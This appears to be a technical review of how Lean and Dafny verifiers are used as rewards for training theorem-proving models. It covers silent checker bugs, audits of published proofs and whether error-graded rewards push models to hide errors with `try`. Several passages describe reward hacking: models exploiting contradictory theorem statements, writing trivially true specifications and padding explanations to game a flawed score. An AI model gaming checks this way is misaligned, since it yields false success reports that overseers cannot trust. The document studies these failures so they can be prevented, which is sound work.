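Simpler tests revealed the missing theorem. The command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms behind a named theorem, failed because no theorem of that name existed. Morrison and Rob Lewis also tried the three-line example on an autograder Lewis had written for students' homework, which compares a submission with the teacher's reference file. It reported the missing declaration. A similar tool, SafeVerify, compares each theorem with a reference version and also rejects any axiom outside the standard three.

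| Check | What it examines | Result for an `apply?` proof in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, REPL or project build | Messages from compilation | No errors and no `sorry` warning |
| lean4checker alone | Theorems present in the compiled file | Passes |
| `#print axioms` | Axioms behind a named theorem | Fails: unknown constant |
| Lewis's autograder | Submission against a reference file | Fails: declaration not found |
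| SafeVerify | Reference statement, kernel check and axioms | Fails: theorem not found |

In Lean 4.15.0, which adds the theorem to the environment, the autograder rejects the same script for containing `sorry`.

The axiom listing has also had a bug. In Lean 4.19.0, a theorem with a stray universe level and an ordinary `sorry` could end up in one part of the environment but not in the part that the kernel uses. `#print axioms` then listed no axioms for the theorem. Lean did log an error, so a pipeline that checked the messages would have rejected the proof. It is worth running both checks because they fail under different conditions.

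Neither of them checks whether the theorem is the right one. In Jiang's thread, David Xu posted a file that redefines the square root notation so that the square root of x is x, and then proves that 2 equals the square root of 2. The kernel accepts the proof because, under the new definition, the theorem means that 2 equals 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because the theorem no longer matched the reference statement. This risk arises mainly when a model is allowed to write its own definitions before the theorem, as some provers do.

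Lean users also re-checked the whole miniF2F release. SafeVerify, adapted to Lean 4.9.0, ran overnight and rejected only the `apply?` proof. One other proof ran out of memory but passed on a larger machine. Running the proofs in the newer Lean 4.19.0 was much less useful, since it rejected 73 of them, mostly because library theorems had been renamed. Upgrading Lean fixes known loopholes but also rejects proofs that were valid in the version they were written for, so a pipeline has to upgrade its training data and checker together.

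### Silent failures reported in 2026

Two more recent bugs show that the problem isn't confined to old versions. The first involves a variant of the chaining combinator in which square brackets hold a separate tactic for each new goal. Prinz (2026), in *why does `skip <;> [skip <;> fail]` not fail?*, wanted a script to stop if its second goal remained unsolved, and used `fail`, a tactic that always fails, as a guard. Lean ignored the guard. The shortest example is this one:

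```lean
example : True := by
  skip <;> [skip <;> fail]
  trivial
```

Damiano Testa explained that Lean runs the tactics inside the brackets with error recovery. When one of them throws an exception, the surrounding code catches it and passes it to a logging routine. The exception here was an internal type that Lean uses to abandon a tactic, and the logging routine deliberately skips that type. So Lean recovered from the failure without recording it, which Testa thought was unintended. With a plain `fail` in the brackets, the script does fail, and nobody in the thread explained the difference.

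`True` has a trivial proof, so Lean did not accept a false statement in this example. The bug is a problem for people who rely on strict tactics to expose unfinished work, because a strict tactic in the wrong place may do nothing.

The second bug affected `apply`, one of the most common tactics in Lean, and was still present in version 4.28.0-rc1. Mathlib had defined a variant of `apply` with optional settings. When a script left the settings out, Lean could read the same line either as the built-in tactic or as Mathlib's variant. If both readings led to an error, Lean reported neither error and closed the goal with `sorry`. In a small test case, a script supplied text where the theorem needed a number, and Lean logged no error. Mathlib has since changed its syntax so that the two can't be confused.

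This time Lean still warned that the declaration used `sorry`, but a pipeline that counts only errors would have found none. If the reward is based on errors, a proof that failed this way could score higher than an honest attempt with one visible mistake, and perhaps as high as a correct proof.

### What audits of released proofs found

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited the published proofs of three well-known provers. It obtained 635 proofs from two of them, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and none used an unexpected axiom, if the axioms that come from trusting Lean's compiler are allowed. When those were disallowed, all the DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 of the Kimina proofs failed because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code instead of constructing a full proof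 for the kernel. The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had nothing to audit, because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

The clean result for DeepSeek is less informative than it looks. The original release had 439 miniF2F proofs, and removing the faulty one leaves 438, so Yang and colleagues seem to have audited the corrected files. Their result also covers only the proofs DeepSeek chose to publish, and does not show how often a faulty proof earned a reward during training.

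The problem statements are a larger source of error. Yang and colleagues used an automatic similarity measure to compare formal statements with the original problems, and estimated that 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from the miniF2F test set did not match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and collected 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, Lean could certify a serious fault, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. The same problem can appear in several versions, so these figures are not error rates. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit of ProofNet, judged 204 of 367 statements unfaithful to the original problem, and 104 of those were false.

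If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, a prover can derive any conclusion from them. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But in Lean's definition 0 always counts as a period, so no word could satisfy the assumptions. DeepSeek's revised paper includes a proof in which its model exploited this contradiction. Such a proof passes every check on axioms and placeholders because the proof is valid and the error is in the theorem statement.

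Faulty problem statements can also lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina model had solved none of the original versions, which were impossible to prove, but solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively.

### What researchers now advise

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a version of Lean without the known bugs, inspecting the output of `#print axioms`, and basing the reward on the strictest verification available. They also describe comparator, a newer tool from the Lean community that limits the permitted axioms and excludes `native_decide`, though they don't consider it sufficient by itself. For unsolved problems, they advise benchmark writers to use `proof_wanted` instead of ending the statement with `sorry`. Lean adds a theorem that ends in `sorry` to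 the environment, so a later proof can cite it as if it had been proved. With `proof_wanted`, Lean checks that the statement makes sense but doesn't add it to the environment.

People can also automate the axiom check. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026) applies `#print axioms` to all 56 declarations in a project and compares each result with an expected text. If an axiom or a `sorry` appears anywhere, the build fails.

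Rute urged DeepSeek to combine several checks instead of looking for one perfect test. A reply in the same thread went further and advised every laboratory to build the safest available checker into training from the start. Stricter checking would slow the pipeline, but discovering a flaw after the computing budget is spent would be worse. With a success-only reward, the slowdown may be modest because the pipeline can run the ordinary check first and apply the strict one only to proofs that pass. On hard problems, most attempts would fail the first check.

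## Which training rewards grade failed proofs by their errors, and how well do they work?

Most published Lean provers learned from success alone. A typical example is *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), whose reward gives every failed proof the same score, whether the proof contained a syntax error or ran out of time. Fewer designs use the errors. *LeanPolish* (2026), a paper on shortening proofs, lists four that use compiler-rejected tactics as negative examples. One is Kim and Yun's reward, which scores every tactic in a failed proof according to where the first error occurs.

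### A score for every tactic

Kim and Yun split each proof into its tactics, T₁, T₂ and so on, in the order in which they start in the text. If Lean rejects the proof, let T_j be the first tactic with an error. Each tactic T_k then gets this score:

$$\varphi(T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts the proof} \\ -0.05 & \text{if Lean rejects it and } k < j \\ -0.1 & \text{if Lean rejects it and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

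The last line is a rule called first-error propagation, which counts every tactic after the first failed one as failed too. Kim and Yun justify the rule by arguing that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after the first error builds on that error. That is a fair description of a flat script, but in a script with bullets, Lean can check the second bullet normally after the first has failed. The rule still gives a correct second bullet the same −0.1 as the broken first one.

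The scores feed into GRPO as a second advantage. For each tactic, Kim and Yun subtract the share of the group's attempts that succeeded:

$$A_{\text{tactic}} = \varphi(T_k) - \operatorname{mean}(g_1,\dots,g_G)$$

Here g is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. The usual success-based advantage applies to every token of the proof. The tactic advantage applies only to the first token of each tactic, because the choice of tactic, such as `omega` or `have`, determines much of what follows. That first token is normally part of the tactic's name.

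Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. The success-based advantage is about 1.73 for the accepted proof and −0.58 for each failed one. In the accepted proof, the first token of each tactic gets another 0.75. In a failed proof, that token gets another −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from there on, so the error report only changes the total from about −0.88 to −0.93. If all four attempts fail, the success-based advantage is zero, leaving only the tactic scores of −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from there on. Both scores are negative, so training still pushes down the sound steps, but half as hard as the faulty ones.

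Kim and Yun treat any tactic missing from the error log as sound, even if goals remain open, so an error that `try` catches does not count. Such a tactic gets −0.05 unless an earlier tactic has failed. A proof that exceeds the time limit scores zero on both rewards, so in a group with no successes, timing out scores better than failing in any other way.

Kim and Yun connect their scores to potential-based reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that extra rewards leave the best strategy unchanged if each one equals the change in a fixed function of the current state, called the potential. The ideal potential for a prover would be the probability that a partial proof can still be completed. It would rise while the proof stays free of errors and drop to zero at the first mistake. Kim and Yun don't compute this probability, and they claim no guarantee for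 the scores they use instead. Their scores couldn't be changes in a fixed potential, because the same opening tactics earn 1 each in a successful proof and −0.05 each in a failed one.

### What the tactic scores added

The main experiments used two provers with 7 billion parameters each, STP-Lean and an early version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. STP-Lean had learned by inventing conjectures and trying to prove them, and Kim and Yun first trained the DeepSeek model on 500,000 of STP's proofs. For the reinforcement learning, they drew 10,000 random problems from STP's data and had the model attempt each one four times. The models wrote Lean code without reasoning in words first, and a run took about 22 hours on four graphics cards.

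The table shows the results for STP-Lean, with the standard deviations that Kim and Yun report. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeds.

| Training of STP-Lean | miniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| Success-only GRPO | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| Success and tactic scores | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
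| Both, without first-error propagation | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic of a failed proof | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |

On miniF2F, adding the tactic scores to success-only GRPO gained 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 test problems. The standard deviation of each figure is 0.5. On ProofNet, the two methods tied, slightly below the untrained model. With 32 attempts, the model trained on the combined reward solved 18.6% of ProofNet, compared with 17.4% for success-only training and 17.2% for no training. Tactic scores alone barely changed the miniF2F result. Kim and Yun explain that these scores give frequent feedback but no overall objective, so the model settles too early.

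The second prover gained less. On miniF2F it went from 57.2% to 57.4 ± 0.4% with success-only training and to 57.8 ± 0.4% with the combined reward. Training on tactic scores alone also reached 57.8%, with a spread of 1 point. On ProofNet the combined reward reached 18.5 ± 0.3%, against 17.6 ± 0.8% for success-only training. All the figures come from final checkpoints, so the spreads probably reflect repeated sampling from one trained model. If so, they leave out variation between training runs and understate the uncertainty.

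Kim and Yun also ran ablations, each removing or changing one part of the method. The most informative is the equal-penalty experiment, which gives every tactic of a failed proof −0.1, so the position of the error no longer matters. Apart from the treatment of timeouts, the score then depends only on whether the proof succeeded, with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. This version still solved 58.7% of miniF2F, and with 32 attempts it beat the full method, 57.7% to 57.1%. So most of the small gain on miniF2F may not come from Lean's error reports. On ProofNet, the full method was about one percentage point ahead, or roughly two of 186 problems.

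Other changes to the method also suggest that the gain comes from where the credit is placed. When Kim and Yun spread the tactic advantage over all of a tactic's tokens, miniF2F fell to 57.8%, about the same as success-only training. Putting it on the last token gave 57.5%. But raising the penalty for failed tactics from −0.1 to −0.5 left miniF2F at 59.2% and lowered ProofNet only to 18.6%. Removing first-error propagation lowered miniF2F by one point, again close to the size of the spread.

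Other training details can matter as much as the reward. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* reports a controlled comparison on an 8-billion-parameter prover. Cutting the time limit for checking each proof from 60 to 13 seconds lowered the single-attempt success rate from 62.4% to 59.8%, twice the difference that Kim and Yun's tactic scores made on miniF2F. With the longer limit, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 72.8% to 71.3%. This is consistent with the model becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve while its attempts became less varied.

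Grading by tactic also adds little to a success-only reward when the whole proof is one tactic. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes an attempt to check a model's reasoning on logic problems by having it write a full Lean proof after each explanation in words. The model earned the reward on only 13.77% of one problem set and 4.35% of another. The few proofs that compiled were typically a single call to a tactic such as `simp` and bore little relation to the explanation. The model's accuracy and soundness were both lower than those of a model trained on final answers.

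### Grading the successes instead

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, gave every failed proof the same score and tried grading the successful ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{failed}} & \text{if Lean rejects the proof} \\ R_{\text{success}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{count}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{automation}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{goals}} & \text{if Lean accepts it} \end{cases}$$

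The count term is the number of tactics. The automation term averages a "power" value over the tactics, taken from a fixed list in which tools such as `ring` and `simp` rank as powerful. The goal term scores a tactic by how far it reduces the number of open goals:

$$R_{\text{goals}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{goals after}}{\text{goals before}}\right)$$

A tactic that closes one of two goals scores 0.5, and one that closes the last goal scores 1. A tactic that changes nothing scores 0, and so does a useful one that splits a goal in two.

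Ji and colleagues started from a distilled 7B version of Kimina-Prover Preview, which solved 63.1% of miniF2F within 32 attempts. Training on success and failure alone raised this to 68.4%. They then added each term separately, with a weight of 1. The count term gave 69.2% (two more problems than the simple reward), the automation term 68.0% (one fewer) and the goal term 67.2% (three fewer). The paper gives no spread for these differences. Ji and colleagues concluded that the simple reward was sufficient, though they consider finer rewards worth exploring.

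The result for the count term is also hard to interpret. The text describes shorter proofs as better, but the printed formula sets the reward equal to the number of tactics, which would favour longer proofs if the weight is positive. The formula may be missing a minus sign or some rescaling.

Errors in a failed proof don't affect this reward, so catching one makes no difference. Ji and colleagues used Lean's errors in another way, by letting their model submit a proof partway through its reasoning, read Lean's messages and write a corrected version. The 68.4% includes one such correction. First attempts alone solved 64.7%, and ordinary reinforcement learning without the messages reached 65.5%. So nearly all the advantage over ordinary training came from letting the model read the errors and try again. This gives the model some incentive to leave its errors visible, since `try` would remove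 messages it needs for the correction.

They also dealt with the shortage of successes by keeping only problems that the model solved in between one-eighth and half of its attempts. They sampled 24 proofs for each problem and used only groups that contained both successes and failures. This ensures that every group provides a training signal, without the need to rank failed proofs. But it discards the hardest problems and leaves stronger models with fewer problems to train on. The filter left 3,800 problems for the Kimina model but only 1,700 for the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which improved by just one point.

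### Failing tactics as negative examples

Some provers build a proof one tactic at a time, trying several at each proof state. This search produces many failed tactics, which developers can use for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) paired each tactic on a completed proof path with one that caused a Lean error in the same proof state. A round of direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs raised the miniF2F score from 64.58% to 64.98% with 64 search passes, and from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048. The scores varied by 3 to 4 points between samples of runs. Xin and colleagues call the improvement consistent because the DPO model stayed ahead as the number of passes grew, but those results are not independent because they draw on the same pool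 of runs.

Wrapping a tactic in `try` avoids a penalty here, because the tactic then never causes an error and so can't become a negative example. It becomes a positive example only if the search goes on to finish the proof.

Training against errors can also reduce the number of theorems a model proves. In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train ReProver, a prover that looks up relevant library theorems before suggesting each tactic. They trained it to prefer tactics that Lean accepts over tactics that Lean rejects, whether or not the accepted ones led to a proof. When they refreshed the training pairs as the model changed, the share of valid tactics among its top eight suggestions rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the share of theorems it proved fell from 52.76% to between 50.25% and 50.90%, depending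 on how they chose the pairs. With a fixed set of pairs generated in advance, it proved at most 36%.

The model made fewer errors but also proved fewer theorems. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that an accidental link between validity and length in the pairs taught it to write longer tactics that were not necessarily useful.

*OptProver* (2026) uses valid but unproductive tactics as negative examples, along with tactics that cause errors. It scores a tactic 2 if it is on a completed proof path, 1 if it changes the proof state but doesn't lead to a proof within the search budget, and 0 if it causes an error. In each training pair, the preferred tactic scores 2 and the other scores 1 or 0. A caught error would probably still count against the model, because the preference depends on whether the branch ends in a proof.

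### Counting goals instead of errors

Rajaee and colleagues had more success with a reward based on the number of open goals. A tactic that Lean rejects scores 0. Any other tactic gets a score that depends on x, the number of goals before the tactic minus the number after it:

$$R(x) = 2\ln\left(1 + e^{x/2}\right)$$

This function is always positive and grows with x. Closing one goal earns about 1.95, leaving the number of goals unchanged earns 1.39, and splitting one goal into two earns 0.95. The model therefore earns a reward for catching an error. On a goal that `omega` can't prove, `omega` scores 0 but `try omega` scores 1.39, more than `constructor` would earn for correctly splitting an "and".

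Trained with GRPO on this reward, the model proved 53.21% of the theorems, up from 52.76%. The share of valid tactics among its top eight rose to 51.0%, and it needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems. The paper reports no spread for the 0.45-point gain. The comparison with DPO also can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method, since both changed. Rajaee and colleagues note that the trained model lost more of the theorems ReProver had proved when they needed several steps, and suggest looking more than one step ahead. The low score for splitting a goal may partly explain these losses.

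Search programs sometimes use similar scores without training on them. *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities in Lean, scores unfinished proofs to decide which to extend. Its heuristic counts new lines that begin with words such as `have` and `suffices`, gives a bonus for some edits that compile, and deducts 0.2 if a Lean check times out. The line count measures only structure, and Lean separately checks the proofs of the new claims. A misleading score can waste search time, but it doesn't change the model.

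### Program verifiers and a larger gain

The strongest evidence for grading failed proofs comes from software verification. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer writes a specification of what the code must do, and the verifier turns it into a list of statements for an automatic solver to prove. The programmer adds annotations, such as facts that stay true throughout a loop, to help the solver.

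*Re:Form* (2025) describes an early attempt to train a model on the Dafny verifier's results. The model had to write specifications for existing code and was rewarded partly for passing the verifier. It learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true. The remedy was to add a reward based on the specifications' logical strength.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, fixed the specification and scored each program by the share of its obligations that the verifier could prove. They sorted obligations into five categories, such as conditions that must hold when a method ends and safety checks on array access. For each category c they counted the required obligations N_c before training on the problem began. If the verifier reports e_c failures, the score is

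$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)/N_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where w_c is the weight of the category and both sums skip categories with no obligations. Suppose a coding task has two end conditions with weight 1 and four safety checks with weight 0.5. A program that fails one end condition and passes everything else scores (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67. Full verification adds a bonus of 2, so no partial proof can come close to a complete one. A program that tells the verifier to assume something it should prove loses 3 points.

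Because N_c is fixed in advance, a model can't improve its score by adding easy obligations. The number of failures still comes from the verifier's report, which caused a problem much like Lean's silent failures. A program that doesn't compile produces no failed obligations, so the formula would give it a perfect 1. Ma and colleagues had to explicitly set the score to 0 for such programs.

They compared this reward with a success-only one in otherwise matching runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. When the model had to write both the code and its proof, the graded reward raised the share of verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5%, while the success-only reward raised it to 71.0%. When the model only had to add annotations to correct code, the graded reward raised the share from 67.4% to 76.7%, and the success-only reward raised it to 75.2%.

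The 22.5-point gap on the first task is far larger than any gain in theorems proved in the Lean experiments. A second model that repaired proofs during training accounts for only a small part of the gap, since the graded reward reached 88.7% without that model. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where a success-only reward gives no signal. That can't be the full explanation, because the two tasks began with almost the same success rate and only one showed a large benefit. They reported the checkpoint from each run that did best on the test problems, which inflates all the trained results.

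It is unclear how much of this would carry over to Lean. Dafny annotations state facts for a solver instead of running tactics, so a program has no equivalent of `try` to catch a failed obligation. In Lean, a fixed total would stop a model from padding its proof with easy goals, but subtracting reported errors from that total would still miss every error that a combinator caught.

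## Why would such a reward favour proofs that hide their errors?

Suppose two provers are trained on a simple error-graded reward that gives 1 for a proof Lean accepts and −0.1 for every error in a proof Lean rejects. The first writes in a plain style, with bullets that leave each failure visible. It proves 10% of its problems, and its failed proofs contain five errors each. The second wraps its tactics in `try` and `any_goals`. It proves only 8%, but each of its failed proofs ends in a single unsolved-goals error. These figures, like those in the calculations that follow, are invented to show what the formulas imply.

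The expected rewards are:

- plain style: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−0.5) = −0.35
- hiding style: 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × (−0.1) = −0.012

The hiding prover is worse than the plain one but scores much higher. The plain prover would have to solve about 33% of its problems to match that score. Even if the hiding prover never solved anything, its expected score would be −0.1, still higher than the plain prover's.

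More generally, let p be a style's success rate, e its average number of errors per failed proof, and c the penalty per error. The expected reward is p − c(1 − p)e, and the hiding style comes out ahead when

$$p_{\text{plain}} - p_{\text{hide}} < c\,\big[(1-p_{\text{plain}})\,e_{\text{plain}} - (1-p_{\text{hide}})\,e_{\text{hide}}\big]$$

The left side is the success rate lost by hiding errors, and the right side is the penalty avoided. In the example, hiding errors lowers the success rate by 0.02 and avoids a penalty of 0.358. The two styles earn the same reward when the penalty is about 0.0056 per error, and the better prover earns more if the penalty is smaller than that. If hiding errors does not lower the success rate at all, it earns more reward at any penalty.

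Cutting the penalty would solve the problem if training followed the expected reward directly, but GRPO first rescales the rewards within each group.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem and all fail. Three are in the plain style and score −0.5, and one hides its errors and scores −0.1. The mean is −0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.173, so the hiding attempt gets an advantage of 0.3/0.173, or about 1.73, and each plain attempt gets about −0.58.

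Here GRPO reinforces a failed proof with one visible error as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct proof among four attempts under a success-only reward, because both get an advantage of 1.73.

Dividing every penalty by ten makes the rewards −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.01, but the advantage is still 1.73 because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. When one attempt in a group of G scores higher than the rest and the rest are equal, its advantage is √(G − 1), however small the gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives a version of the formula that adds a small constant to the standard deviation. This would noticeably reduce the advantage only if the penalties were about as small as the constant.

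When the group contains a correct proof, that proof still earns far more than a failed attempt that hides its errors. If one of the plain attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.1, and the advantages are about 1.67, −0.77, −0.77 and −0.12. Training then discourages the hiding attempt too, but only about a sixth as strongly as the plain failures.

This reply is strong for easy problems and weak for hard ones. At a success rate of 10%, all four attempts fail about 66% of the time. At 2%, they all fail about 92% of the time. To see the combined effect, put one hiding attempt in a group with three plain ones, keep the success rates of 8% and 10%, and average over every possible outcome:

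| Reward | Average advantage of the hiding attempt |
|---|---|
| Success only | −0.03 |
| −0.1 per error | 1.24 |
| −0.01 per error | 1.14 |

A success-only reward slightly discourages hiding errors, because hiding succeeds slightly less often. Grading by errors makes the reward favour hiding instead, and cutting the penalty tenfold barely helps. Ignoring the small constant, the average stays above 1.1 for any penalty greater than zero, so setting the penalty below the break-even point of 0.0056 does not help here.

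The reward stops favouring proofs that hide their errors only when every proof in the group does so. If all four failures then contain one error each, their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero. The model again learns nothing from its failures, and its success rate has dropped from 10% to 8%.

Some variants of GRPO behave differently. Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi describe, does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group of four failures, the hiding attempt then gets an advantage of 0.3, compared with 0.75 for a lone success under a success-only reward, and smaller penalties reduce the hiding attempt's advantage in proportion. The break-even condition applies again. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer has the same reward. This removes all-fail groups under a success-only reward but would keep them under graded penalties, which make their rewards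 unequal. A filter that requires at least one accepted proof, like the one Ji and colleagues used, would remove all-fail groups under either reward.

### When each tactic has its own score

Hiding errors can also increase the reward under Kim and Yun's tactic scores. For example, if a proof has six tactics and the third, `omega`, causes the first error, the two tactics before it get −0.05 each and the other four get −0.1 each, a total of −0.5.

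With `try omega` in place of `omega`, the failure never enters the error log, so the third tactic counts as sound. If nothing else goes wrong until the end of the block, all six tactics get −0.05 and the total is −0.3, even though the proof has made no more progress than before.

The exact gain depends on what happens to the goal that `try` leaves open. If a later tactic needs that goal closed, it will probably fail, and the first error merely moves down the script. If no later tactic fails, Lean reports unsolved goals at the word `by`, which comes before the first tactic and isn't a tactic itself. Kim and Yun's paper does not specify which tactic, if any, should bear that error. The possibilities lead to quite different totals:

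| Version of the six-tactic proof | Total of the tactic scores |
|---|---|
| `omega` fails at step 3 | −0.5 |
| `try omega` at step 3, unsolved goals charged to no tactic | −0.3 |
| `try omega` at step 3, unsolved goals charged to the last tactic | −0.35 |
| `try omega` at step 3, step 5 then fails | −0.4 |
| `try omega` at step 3, unsolved goals charged to the first tactic | −0.6 |

Hiding helps in every case except the last, where it hurts. A program that matches errors to tactics by position would most likely assign the error to no tactic, since the word `by` lies outside all of them. Inside an intermediate claim, however, the nested `by` is part of the `have` tactic, so the program might assign the error to `have`, and wrapping the claim's proof in `try` would gain little. The number of tactics is also uncertain, because Kim and Yun take them from Lean's syntax tree, which may list `try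 omega` and the `omega` inside it separately. The script would then have seven tactics and a total of −0.35 instead of −0.3.

Where the scores are applied matters more than their totals, because Kim and Yun apply each one to the first token of its tactic. At the third step, the model chooses between starting with `omega`, which leads to −0.1, and starting with `try`, which leads to −0.05. Both scores are negative, but this kind of update shifts probability from the worse option towards the better one, which here is `try`. The first tokens of steps four to six also get a smaller penalty after `try`. In an accepted proof every tactic scores 1, so a `try` that did nothing gets as much credit as the step that closed the goal.

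The incentive to hide errors is weaker than in the error-counting example because Kim and Yun do not divide the tactic scores by the group's spread, so smaller penalties have a smaller effect. The tactic scores for `omega` and `try` differ by 0.05. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, the first token of each tactic in that attempt gets about 2.48 in total, roughly fifty times that difference. The preference for `try` could easily be lost among these larger signals on problems the model sometimes solves, but the tactic scores are the only signal on problems it never solves.

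Kim and Yun could also object that the milder score is correct. A caught failure leaves the proof state unchanged, so the step is logically sound and later steps start from a valid state. They argue for penalizing everything after the first error because the later steps build on something broken, which isn't true after a no-op.

The objection is right about soundness, but even `skip`, which does nothing, is sound on every goal. Kim and Yun describe a related weakness in their trained model, which attempted a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad about functions on the integers. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which can't reason about an unknown function. Only the failing `omega` and the tactics after it got the harsher penalty. The substitutions got the milder one because they were logically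 valid, although Kim and Yun call this route "strategically unproductive". A score based on the error log can't distinguish sound steps that help from sound steps that don't, and `try` can turn many failing tactics into sound steps that don't help.

### Extra rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Misleading bonuses are an old problem in reinforcement learning. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but did not penalize it for riding away. According to Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the program rode in circles around the starting point, because it earned the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away.

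Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell set out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), avoids this problem and leaves the best strategy unchanged. If Φ is the potential, a step from state s to state s′ earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor for later rewards and equals 1 if they count in full. A bicycle that approaches the goal gains potential and one that turns back loses it again. With no discounting, a full circle earns nothing.

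The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1 and the bonuses for a whole attempt of N steps are added together. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, examines the two remaining terms. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is harmless because it is the same whatever the learner does. The final potential Φ(s_N) can change which behaviour scores best, because the learner's actions determine where an attempt ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals favour the worthless state by 1,000 to 110. To keep the guarantee, the potential must be zero wherever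 an attempt stops.

For Lean, one could set the potential to minus the number of open goals. Closing a goal would then add 1 to the reward, splitting a goal in two would subtract 1, and a caught failure would add nothing. But once the final potential is set to zero, every failed proof of the same theorem has the same total. Standard GRPO, which compares whole proofs, would again give every proof in a group of failures an advantage of zero. A potential can help a method that credits individual steps, but it can't rank whole failed proofs without losing the guarantee. Error-graded rewards are attractive when no proof succeeds because they provide that ranking.

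Kim and Yun relate their tactic scores to this theory by building a potential backward from the end of each finished proof. They set the potential of the last state to zero, then choose each earlier value so that the difference in potential between consecutive states equals the score of the tactic between them. The starting state then has a potential of 0.5 for the six-tactic proof that fails at `omega`, 0.3 for the version with `try` (assuming no tactic bears the unsolved-goals error), and −6 for a successful proof of six tactics.

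All three proofs start from the same state, the theorem with nothing yet proved. In Grześ's equation, the starting potential drops out of the comparison because it doesn't depend on the learner's actions. Here it depends on everything the prover does afterwards, so it stays in the comparison and the version with `try` keeps its lead of 0.2. Grześ notes that a potential may change during training under fairly mild conditions, but that doesn't cover a potential whose value depends on actions the prover hasn't yet taken. Any list of step rewards could be described as changes in such a potential, including the bonuses that sent the bicycle round in circles. Kim and Yun accordingly claim no guarantee.

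### Experiments with lenient verifiers

In 2026, several groups tested what happens when a model trains on a verifier with a known weakness. None of the experiments below used Lean's error log, so they are evidence about the general mechanism and only indirectly about `try`.

In the closest parallel, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Ten features describe each request, and their 124,416 combinations are few enough to calculate exactly which features settled each decision. The researchers could therefore score every explanation correctly while training the model on a flawed score.

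One flawed score checked only whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the flawed score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in another. One explanation from late in training listed eight features when three were enough. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. In ten replication runs with other models and settings, training on the flawed score always gave a worse result than training on the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the gap varied too much to predict.

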